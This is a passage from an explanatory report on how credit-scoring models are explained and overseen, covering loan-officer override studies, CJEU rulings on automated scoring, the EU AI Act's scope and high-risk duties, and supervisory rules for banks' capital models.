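The design limits what a lender can conclude. Participants imagined themselves as applicants, with a small payment at stake, and someone who had really been refused a loan would probably check the decision more carefully. They came from an online panel and saw each type of error only once. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment could not test whether any of the four explanations is better than none. The only correct refusal was easy to judge, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of their credit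 limit. The data list may therefore have helped people judge decisions better, or it may only have made them more willing to object when a high earner was refused.

In the two flawed-logic cases, the "right" answer was the researchers' prediction. Almost half of the data-list group accepted the refusal of the £280,000 earner, and a real lender might have agreed with them. The algorithm was also far simpler than the models that cause supervisors trouble. Every explanation in the experiment described the tree accurately. A lender whose model had 500 trees would have to derive its factor list from Shapley values or something similar, and that list could mislead.

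### Loan officers who overrule the model

According to the messages in the experiment, the algorithm only helped the lender's staff find risky applications and did not decide alone. Several studies have measured how much such staff add. Overruling an accurate model does harm unless the reviewer is good at picking out its errors. Suppose a model decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly and a loan officer overrules it 50 times. If the officer picked those cases at random, they would correct about 5 errors and create about 45. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the officer improves on the model only when more than half of the overruled decisions were wrong, although only a tenth of all the model's decisions are.

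Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender that let a model make all its loan decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought loan officers back because a cap on interest rates had led the model to reject so many applicants that the business could not grow. An officer now reads the model's report, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision.

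The model had advised refusal for 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. The officers also lent more than the model recommended (161,846 yuan on average, against 126,947), at lower interest rates (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer (25 months against 17). Their changes increased profit on 52% of loans, but reduced it on average by 0.5% of the amount lent, because the losses from bad changes were much larger than the gains from good ones. Even with extreme values capped, the worst change lost 27% of the amount lent and the best gained 11%.

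These figures cover only loans that officers approved. The comparison is also partly hypothetical, because where the model had advised refusal, Chen and colleagues calculated its profit as if the lender had made the loan on the model's suggested terms. The result therefore shows more about how well officers set the terms of a loan than about whether they were right to grant it.

Loan officers do worse than models in direct comparisons. Liu compared officers' decisions on more than 30,000 loans at a large Chinese lender from 2011 to 2015 with those of a machine-learning rule, and the rule did better. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, this was partly because officers used fewer of the available facts and gave too much weight to striking ones. They also describe a study of car loans in which human underwriters did worse than a machine, partly because they cut prices to win business.

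Reviewers may be weakest at catching discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The fair AI reduced but did not eliminate gender bias in their decisions, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), which concluded that human oversight alone is not enough. A likely reason is that reviewers, like refusal notices, deal with one applicant at a time.

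### Officials' doubts about a human in the loop

On May 21, 2026, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities in the major economies, considered human checks of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They thought firms should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before generative AI.

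The remarks concerned generative AI, which produces text and other content, rather than the scoring models in the studies above. The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, extended the doubt to AI agents in a speech on June 30, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements may be needed. Members of the AI Consortium, which Breeden co-chairs, had made a similar point that month. They suggested more testing as an alternative, including war games in which firms see how a system responds to unfamiliar data.

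Financial authorities still support human review. The FSB (2026) opened a consultation on AI in June, and its 12 proposed practices include human oversight, explainability, data governance and the management of performance, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The European Banking Authority, which writes detailed rules for EU banks, was pressing for more human oversight. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that in May the authority was meeting national supervisors to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work handed to AI, including repetitive back-office tasks.

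### Information, authority and time

Supporters of human review can reply that it fails mostly when firms do it badly. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, only some loan evaluators saw the model's main reasons. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that these evaluators did not overrule the model much more often than the others, but were better at choosing when to overrule it. They could notice when the model's reasons were inconsistent. They turned away fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, although too much disagreement with the model made decisions worse.

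This appears to contradict the FCA experiment, in which seeing the model's logic made people less likely to challenge it, but the two groups differed. Lu's evaluators assessed loans at a real lender, while the FCA's participants saw five invented cases. Inconsistent reasons do not seem to have alerted those participants. For the refusal that ignored income, three of the four explanations showed the most important factor, a record free of debt collection accounts, as counting in the applicant's favour. Readers of these explanations still challenged the refusal less often than the data-list group did. An explanation that helps a loan officer may therefore still mislead a customer.

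Reviewers also help when they have information the model lacks. At the Chinese lender, officers did better when their notes covered things like the borrower's suppliers, family support or the background to a lawsuit. Chen and colleagues' estimates imply a gain of roughly 0.2% to 0.9% of the amount lent. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2026) proposes that human underwriters protect car lenders when a shock makes a model's training data a poor guide. That would help most in the months before loan results reveal the problem.

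A reviewer can correct a machine's recommendation only if allowed to depart from it. In a randomised experiment, Costello, Down and Mehta gave half of a group of firms that sell on credit more freedom to do so. Chen and colleagues report that the extra freedom led to a larger fall in credit risk, especially with private customers who had no social media accounts. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me (2025)* describes an experiment at a large European savings bank in which bankers had the final say over AI investment advice. The results were evidence against the concern that people would inefficiently overrule good advice.

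Discretion also lets reviewers' own interests influence their decisions. Personal ties and pressure to meet targets cost the Chinese lender roughly 0.6% to 1.1% of the amount lent. In July 2024 the lender began to count defaults explicitly when it assessed its officers. After that, the officers' knowledge of borrowers added more value and most of these conflicts of interest did less harm, but complicated cases and tiredness did more harm.

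Complicated applications cost more than any other factor, about 0.7% to 1.4% of the amount lent. Officers also did slightly worse at busy times and in the half hour before dinner. Careful review takes time that few firms can give to every decision. Reviewing 100,000 applications a year at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 30 officers. A lender can justify that on business loans averaging 161,846 yuan. It could not spend half an hour on every paragraph a chatbot drafts or every step an agent takes, the uses that the British and FSB officials had in mind.

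## European Union: court rulings and legislation on credit scoring

In the EU, a credit applicant's legal rights depend partly on the part a person plays in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The GDPR left unclear what happens when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, answered that question in December 2023. In February 2025 it ruled on what the scoring company has to explain.

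### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely consumers are to pay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group did. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman, OQ, whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from the company. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the facts it had used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

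The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score counts by itself as an automated decision.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU found that the score met all three conditions. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. On the effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

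The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in applicants' protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody complains. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and protects the person's rights. The applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and the CJEU left that question for it to decide.

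The holding depends on how lenders use the score. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that it was debatable whether a SCHUFA score was a decision, and that the CJEU settled the point by relying on the Wiesbaden court's account. A bank that almost always follows the score cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusals. The Chinese lender in the previous section would probably be in a different position, because its officers often lent against the model's advice.

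An applicant may therefore learn less about a refusal when a loan officer has weighed the score and made the decision, because the GDPR guarantees information about the logic of a decision only when it is automated. American lenders must give reasons for a refusal whether or not the decision was automated.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a company must explain

In the second case, a mobile operator refused a woman (CK) a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The company went to court, claiming that this would reveal trade secrets.

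The company lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not let her understand how it had reached her score. The ruling became final, but the Vienna city council, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had done enough, although it had supplied nothing more. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what information the company had to give her.

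According to the expert, the company would have to disclose its data on CK, the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to want a check, because the information CK had received indicated very good credit standing, yet the operator had rejected her as unable to pay €10 a month.

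In its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse, which was also the CFPB's position in the circular it has since withdrawn. The CJEU based these requirements on the right to contest a decision, which people cannot exercise effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

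A bare list of inputs is easy to read but insufficient for another reason. The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", and a list of the applicant's payment record, card balance and time in the job does not show how the lender used them. The list does help the applicant find wrong data. Article 15 separately gives people access to their data, so an applicant can ask for both the data and an explanation of how it was used. In the FCA's experiment, no group saw both all the facts the lender held and an explanation of which ones the algorithm had used, so the experiment does not show how well people would judge decisions with both.

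The CJEU suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For the earlier scorecard applicant with a high card balance and a new job, the lender could write that a lower balance would have been enough to get the loan, but a longer time in the job would not. Unlike a Shapley value, this statement does not depend on a reference group. A lender can produce it even for an opaque model by changing the inputs and running the model again.

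The lender still has to choose which changes to mention. The opaque model put the earlier applicant's risk of default at 30%. It would have put the risk at 12% if she had used 10% of her card limit, and at 16% if she had had a ten-year credit history. If the lender refuses anyone above 15%, only the first change would have got her the loan. If it refuses anyone above 20%, either change would have, and the lender could mention one or both. With 50 features, the lender has a very large number of possible changes to choose from. If it also retrains the model every month, the applicant who pays off her card and applies again will face a different version, which may still refuse her.

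A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A model can still remain opaque to the applicant if the authority or court decides to protect the secret.

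A lender that uses its own model to refuse people automatically must explain the decision to them. If it relies strongly on a credit agency's score, the agency must explain instead, as Dun & Bradstreet had to. On request, the company responsible must identify the personal data it used, explain in plain language how the data led to the result, and hand over the data and the score, but it does not have to hand over the algorithm.

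An explanation can meet these requirements without justifying the refusal. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that the law should demand justification instead. A company could truthfully tell an applicant that it lowered her score because of her address, and she might reasonably consider that a bad reason. The judgment gives her some help, because she has to know a reason before she can contest it.

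### The AI Act's definition and the word "may"

The two judgments apply to automated credit decisions even when the calculation is simple. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to AI systems. It defines these as machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The wording closely follows the OECD's definition, and Singapore's guidelines for financial firms contain a similar one.

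The word "may" in the definition means that a system can count as AI without adapting. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirm that learning after deployment is optional. The 500 trees that a lender trains once and uses unchanged for three years therefore fall under the definition. Without "may", the lender could have avoided the law by freezing the model. Because the definition covers both fixed and adaptive models, it does not help a supervisor who wants to single out the adaptive ones.

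The autonomy requirement does not narrow the definition much either. According to the Commission, a system is autonomous enough if a person types in the data and the system produces the output by itself. The tree model that only gives a loan officer a second opinion meets this requirement, although it takes no action itself. Opacity is not part of the definition, so whether a credit model counts as AI depends mostly on whether it "infers".

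### The dispute over logistic regression

The Commission treats four kinds of system as outside the definition because their capacity to infer is too limited:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that follows fixed rules and does not learn from data
- simple predictions, such as always forecasting the historical average price

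The difficulty is in the first group, where the Commission mentions "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Scorecards are usually built with logistic regression. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on it. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) also called the guidelines explicit on this point. Read literally, though, the sentence excludes systems that accelerate or approximate regression, and a scorecard does neither because it is the product of a regression.

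The Commission's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the Act. It accepts that these models can infer but says they do not go beyond basic data processing, while under recital 12 of the Act, inference does go beyond it. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, calls this a contradiction and argues that logistic regression falls within the Act when used for high-risk decisions about people, such as who is eligible for public benefits.

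*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) reports that an earlier compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, listed logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. The final Act has no such list. During the Commission's consultation, industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether such models were AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle the matter, so a lender that relies on the exclusion risks losing in court.

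Poretschkin and Naeven propose grading models by how much the data, rather than people, determine the way a model turns inputs into outputs.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people write the whole rule | Fixed lending rules |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several predefined options to use | Automatic choice of features |
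| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision trees |
| 4 | The features themselves, as well as the rule | Neural networks |

If the guidelines exclude logistic regression, the Act covers level 3 but not level 1, and it is unclear whether it covers level 2. If they do not exclude it, the Act may apply from level 1 upward.

Poretschkin and Naeven then built two scorecards from the same public data on 150,000 borrowers, both using logistic regression to set the points. For the first, a decision tree chose the bands within which values earn the same points, such as ranges of income, and a program selected the features. For the second, people made both choices. If the most data-driven step determines a scorecard's level, the first is at level 3 and the second at level 1.

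The two were almost equally accurate, at 0.852 and 0.850, where 1 is perfect. For earlier payments that were 30 to 59 days late, they had effectively the same bands and nearly the same points. Yet the Act might apply to the first and not to the second. A supervisor could not tell them apart by reading them and would need the lender's records of how it built them. A lender that wants to avoid the Act could choose the bands by hand, which reduced accuracy only slightly in this example.

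### Credit scoring as a high-risk use

Duties under the AI Act depend mainly on how an AI system is used. The Act bans some uses, including social scoring, which judges people on behaviour unrelated to the decision at hand. It classes others as high-risk, including systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score. These systems may discriminate, and they often determine whether someone can get a loan, a home, electricity or a phone.

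In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on these classes and invited comments until June 23 (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include scores that an agency sells to lenders or landlords. They leave out models that assess only companies, detect fraud, value collateral or monitor existing loans for the bank's own risk management. They also leave out credit assessments solely for travel loans or premium credit cards, which the Commission does not regard as essential services. A system that a lender uses for both mortgages and travel loans is high-risk.

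Under the draft, a provider cannot take a scoring system out of the high-risk class by adding human review. Some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, but not if they profile people, and everyone in the SCHUFA case agreed that credit scoring is profiling. A lender whose officers often overrule its model may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the model remains high-risk under the AI Act.

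The provider, which can be a software company or a bank that builds its own model, must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the training data for bias and document the design. The system must log its operation automatically and come with instructions that let the lender interpret its output. Before first using the system, the lender must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. It must then monitor the system, keep the logs and report serious incidents. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) suggests that a lender could use one set of documents for these duties and for voluntary standards, as long as it does not replace the legal classification with a good internal risk rating.

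Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. This gives reviewers the authority to disagree with the system but does not ensure that they know when to do so, as the experiment with Italian and German professionals showed.

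Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the law, but changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A lender could therefore retrain its model every month, within limits it had set beforehand, without a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into later training. This risk is real in lending because lenders get no repayment data from applicants they refuse.

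Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. It applies even if a person made the final decision, so it fills much of the gap that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves when a loan officer refuses an applicant.

### Banking rules and the new timetable

Banks already have to manage and document their models. The European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the AI Act's duties for credit scoring with EU financial law. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, it matched, for example, system monitoring with the risk management that banking law already requires, log-keeping with the record-keeping rules for banks and payment firms, and incident reporting with the duty to report major IT failures. In November 2025 the EBA concluded that the two sets of rules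 did not significantly contradict each other and that it did not immediately need new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. It planned to promote a common approach among supervisors in 2026 and 2027.

In June 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) still described fitting the Act onto existing model rules as a key challenge for the sector. Banking rules can be compatible with the Act without being a substitute for it, because they mainly protect a bank and its depositors from losses, and a model that wrongly refuses good borrowers from one group may cost the bank very little. A bank's existing files are therefore likely to cover monitoring and records better than harm to the applicants it refused.

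Banks have more time to fill such gaps than the original Act allowed. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for credit scoring to December 2, 2027. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date does not depend on when the standards appear.

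Systems in use before that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could put a tree model into service in November 2027 and keep it outside those rules for years. Re-estimating the model on new loans probably would not count as a significant design change, but replacing a scorecard with trees probably would. Lenders therefore have a reason to launch models before the deadline and delay redesigning them, even if a new design would be easier to explain.

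### A binding law and its critics

Critics object to the Act from opposite sides. Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave people more time. This is largely fair for credit scoring, where the main change was the date. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects that the Commission's guidelines would let methods that decide people's access to services escape the law.

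Both objections concern the Act's scope, which is determined in two steps. The first step, deciding whether a system is AI at all, can count one scorecard as AI and exclude another of nearly equal accuracy because their makers chose the bands differently. The second step, sorting systems by use, works fairly well for credit. A lender knows whether it intends to score individuals, and its system stays in the high-risk class even if the lender changes the technique or adds a reviewer.

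Legislators could drop the first step and cover every method of scoring individuals. That would end the dispute over logistic regression and answer the civil-liberties objection, but it would strengthen Raposo's objection by extending the full list of duties to scorecards that a validator can read in a few minutes. They could avoid this by making the duties lighter for models that are easy to check. The Act's high-risk class has no lighter tier, although a simple model takes less work to document.

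A binding law is also slow to enforce and to change. CK won her case in Austria in 2019 and was still trying to enforce the ruling when the CJEU answered the Vienna court in 2025. The EU needed an amending regulation to move a deadline that its own standards bodies could not meet, and lenders had to keep preparing for the original date until days before it. Guidance is easier to correct but also easier to remove, as when the CFPB withdrew its circulars. CK kept her right to an explanation through six years of resistance because it rested on a statute that neither the company nor the city could withdraw.

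## Bank capital models: how much may go unexplained and how often a model may change

The AI Act protects the people a bank scores, while banking law covers the use of the same kind of model to calculate how much capital the bank must hold. Capital is money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It must equal at least 8% of the bank's risk-weighted exposure, which is the total of its loans and other assets, each multiplied by a weight for its risk. Credit risk accounts for about 83% of that total at the largest euro-area banks, according to their supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025). A bank can take the weights from a standard table or, with its supervisor's permission, calculate them with its own models.

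### Why a capital model needs approval

For a mortgage, the international formula for the capital needed per euro lent is

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √0.15 × G(0.999)) / √0.85 ) − PD ]

PD is the probability of default within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The N(…) term is the default rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts PD because the bank should cover ordinary losses from its income.

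Suppose a bank has €10 billion of mortgages and would lose 20% of each loan that defaulted. If its model estimates a PD of 2%, the default rate in the very bad year is 17.6% and the bank needs €313 million of capital. If the model estimates 1%, the rate is 11.0% and the bank needs €201 million, so halving the estimate cuts the capital by 36%.

A bank that underestimates risk when it grants loans loses money on them. If it underestimates risk when it calculates its capital, its owners save money, and the mistake may not show until a bad year. EU law therefore requires a bank to get permission before it uses its own models to calculate capital requirements, and again before it makes a material change to them.

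An opaque model is harder for a supervisor to approve, because the supervisor has to judge whether a low risk estimate reflects safe borrowers or a flawed model. When the Basel Committee, which sets the global standards for banks, first proposed letting banks use their own ratings in 2001, it objected to any "'black box' that is not well understood by bank personnel". Frequent changes cause a separate problem, since a bank may soon be using a different model from the one the supervisor examined and approved. Both problems are already practical, as the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

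### The Financial Stability Institute's proposal

In September 2025 the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors worldwide, published *Managing explanations*. This non-binding proposal gives the personal views of Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025). Under existing guidance, banks have to rate their models by risk and check the riskier ones more strictly. *Managing explanations* points out that because opacity raises the rating, banks face the strictest demands for explanation on the models they are least able to explain.

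Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose treating explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor might conclude that a bank can explain a model "to a certain extent". How much explanation is enough would depend on how critical the use is and how complex the model is. A tool for staff would need little, but a model that refuses customers or determines capital would need much more. A bank might also need several methods of explanation, some for the model's overall behaviour and others for individual results.

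The bank would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by comparing their performance on widely differing inputs. If the complex model was "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could accept it even though it fell somewhat short of the standard for explanation. In return, the bank would test more often whether the results were stable, monitor them continuously, strengthen human oversight and be ready to stop using the model at short notice.

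*Explainability of an AI system*, on the Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch, expresses caution about the condition that the shortfall in explanation be limited. That caution is justified, because nobody has a scale for measuring the shortfall. The condition on performance is hard to apply to capital models because they have to be right about bad years, and banks have few of those on record. One model can clearly beat another on ten years of good data and still be worse in a recession.

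The safeguards also suit capital less well than other uses. A bank can switch off a faulty trading model and stop trading, but it needs a capital figure every day, so it would have to keep an older model or the standard weights ready. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call capital the "trickier" case, but they suggest allowing opaque models to a limited degree because a ban would remove a reason to develop better ones. The limit could be to certain risk categories and exposures, or it could be a stricter output floor.

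They do not name the categories. Mortgages and credit cards are the obvious candidates, because banks have many such loans and see many defaults. Loans to large companies are poor candidates, because those companies seldom default.

An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital. Under the current international standard, once fully phased in, a bank's risk-weighted exposure cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard table gives. If the bank in the example owns only its mortgages and the standard weight is 35%, it needs €280 million of capital under the table. The model with the 1% estimate gives €201 million, which the floor raises to €203 million. With a floor of 90%, the bank would need €252 million, and the most it could save by using an opaque model would fall from €77 million to €28 million.

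A floor works even if nobody understands the model. But if the mortgages are as safe as the model indicates, the bank holds about €50 million more capital than it needs. Once the floor applies, the bank also saves no capital by choosing safer borrowers within the same standard weight, so it has a reason to prefer riskier ones who pay more interest.

### The ECB's guide to internal models

Six weeks before the FSI's proposal, the ECB revised its internal models guide, which banks use to prepare applications. According to the ECB's FAQ, a new section on machine learning covers topics including governance, data, mathematical methods, explainability and the use of the model. The ECB expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

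The word "adequately" also makes explainability a matter of degree, and both documents require complexity to bring a benefit. The FSI's proposal sometimes lets performance compensate for a lack of explanation, while the ECB's wording requires a bank to meet both conditions. The ECB's guide could hardly offer a waiver, because it sets out how the ECB understands and intends to apply the law, and the law itself requires permission.

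That also gives the guide more weight than most guidance. A bank that departs from it breaks no law, but has to persuade the authority that wrote the guide to approve its model. Banks had asked for clarification on machine learning, and the ECB provided it without a public consultation, after discussing the main points with them in online meetings in late 2024. The ECB kept the criteria on explainability, complexity and data when it updated the guide in June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

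Neither document defines an adequate explanation of a capital figure. Vadrevu (2026), in *SHARC*, proposes using Shapley values to divide the capital for market losses among its causes, and tests the method on three invented crises. When American shares fell by 45%, the most of any market, the method identified them as the main cause of the capital requirement. This confirms that the method traces the result back to the inputs, but a supervisor still has to judge whether 45% is a sensible assumption and whether the capital is sufficient, which the method cannot show.

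### Simple models or audited complex ones

Accepting a partly explained model makes sense only if a supervisor can control it through a partial explanation. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, examined when that is possible, first in theory and then on American credit data.

In this set-up, a lender builds a model and a regulator with somewhat different aims oversees it. The regulator cannot take in the whole model and sees only a summary, a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables. It can restrict the lender to a simple model that uses only a few variables, which the regulator can control completely. Or it can allow any model whose summary has the coefficients the regulator has chosen. In the second case, the lender follows the regulator on everything the summary covers and its own preferences on the rest.

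One of their examples is a credit line secured on the borrower's home, which is a good sign in normal times and a bad sign in a downturn. With invented numbers, it lowers the risk of default by 2 percentage points in normal times and raises it by 6 in a downturn. A lender that gives the downturn a weight of 20% counts the credit line as lowering the risk by 0.4 points, while a regulator worried only about downturns wants the model to add 6 points. A summary of the model based on the credit line would remove this disagreement, while one based on past defaults would not, even though past defaults may explain more of the model's predictions.

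Blattner and colleagues call such a summary a targeted explanation. It uses the variables that best predict where lender and regulator disagree, instead of those that best summarise the model. They prove that the regulator does better with an audited complex model than with a simple one exactly when

min E[(f_L − f_R − β·x)²] < min E[(f_R − γ·z)²]

Here f_L is the lender's ideal model and f_R is the regulator's. The variables in the summary are x, those in the simple model are z, and each side takes its lowest value over its coefficients, β or γ. In words, the disagreement must be easier to capture in a few variables than the regulator's ideal model is.

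They tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was a set of boosted trees with 518 variables. The simple models and the summaries each used five. In the fairness test, the regulator wanted a smaller gap between the scores of ethnic minorities and other applicants. In the downturn test, it cared only about accuracy in a bad economy, which the lender weighted at 20%. The table shows the gap in approval rates from the fairness test and the mean squared prediction errors from the downturn test.

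| | Approval gap (points) | Error in a downturn | Error in good times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no audit | 4.55 | 0.1778 | 0.0932 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.79 | 0.1959 | 0.1044 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 0.1752 | 0.1333 |
| Complex model, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1564 | 0.1231 |
| Complex model, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1555 | 0.1246 |

In the fairness test, the targeted audit almost closed the gap, and the lender's predictions were still more accurate than those of either simple model.

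The downturn test is closer to a capital supervisor's concerns, and its results are more mixed. Auditing the complex model clearly reduced its error in a downturn, but the targeted audit was hardly better than the general one. With the lender's own weights, the lender's average error was 0.131 under the targeted audit, 0.142 with the simple model the regulator would impose and 0.123 with a simple model the lender chose. The lender and the regulator would therefore both prefer the targeted audit to the regulator's simple model, though the lender would do better still by choosing its own.

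These results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and can work out its own ideal model, from which it takes the coefficients it demands. Few supervisors could do this for every bank. They also assume that the regulator knows where its aims and the lender's differ. If a bank wants low estimates everywhere, the disagreement is easy to summarise, and a check of average predictions would catch it. If the bank wants low estimates only for certain combinations of features, a summary of five variables could miss them.

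The comparison also puts simple models at a disadvantage. A linear formula with five variables is much cruder than a good scorecard, which can have 20 lines and include the most important combinations of variables. A fair test of whether banks need opaque models would compare the trees with the best model a validator could read. Finally, the downturn was partly hypothetical, because Blattner and colleagues assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all repay in good times and all default in bad ones.

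The study therefore supports the FSI's view that a partial explanation can be enough if the supervisor knows what to look for. It gives less support to waiving explanation in exchange for accuracy, because the unaudited complex model was the most accurate in good times but among the worst in a downturn.

### Which changes need approval again

EU law sorts changes to an approved credit model into three classes. The European Banking Authority proposed new boundaries between them in its *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (March 2026).

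| What the bank must do | Examples from the draft |
|---|---|
| Get approval first | Switching between a simple linear model, a simple non-linear one and a complex one such as a neural network; cutting the risk-weighted exposure covered by the model by 15%, or the bank's total for credit risk by 1.5% |
| Notify the supervisor two months ahead | Changing the weights of risk factors; re-estimating the model on new data beyond the yearly addition of the latest figures; cutting the exposure covered by the model by 5% |
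| Report afterwards, at least once a year | Most other changes |

A bank that replaced a scorecard with a neural network would need approval even if its capital stayed the same. The EBA reasons that such a switch makes the model harder to interpret and challenge. It considered relying on the capital thresholds alone, but this would have exempted about 70% of the changes that needed approval in the past three years, which it thought too many.

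The two-month notice period matters most for adaptive models. A bank that re-estimates its model every month appears to need a separate notice for each version, with an explanation and an independent review, and would always have versions waiting. A model that learns continuously from every new loan has no fixed version to give notice of. The draft therefore makes continuous learning practically impossible in a capital model, although no clause forbids it.

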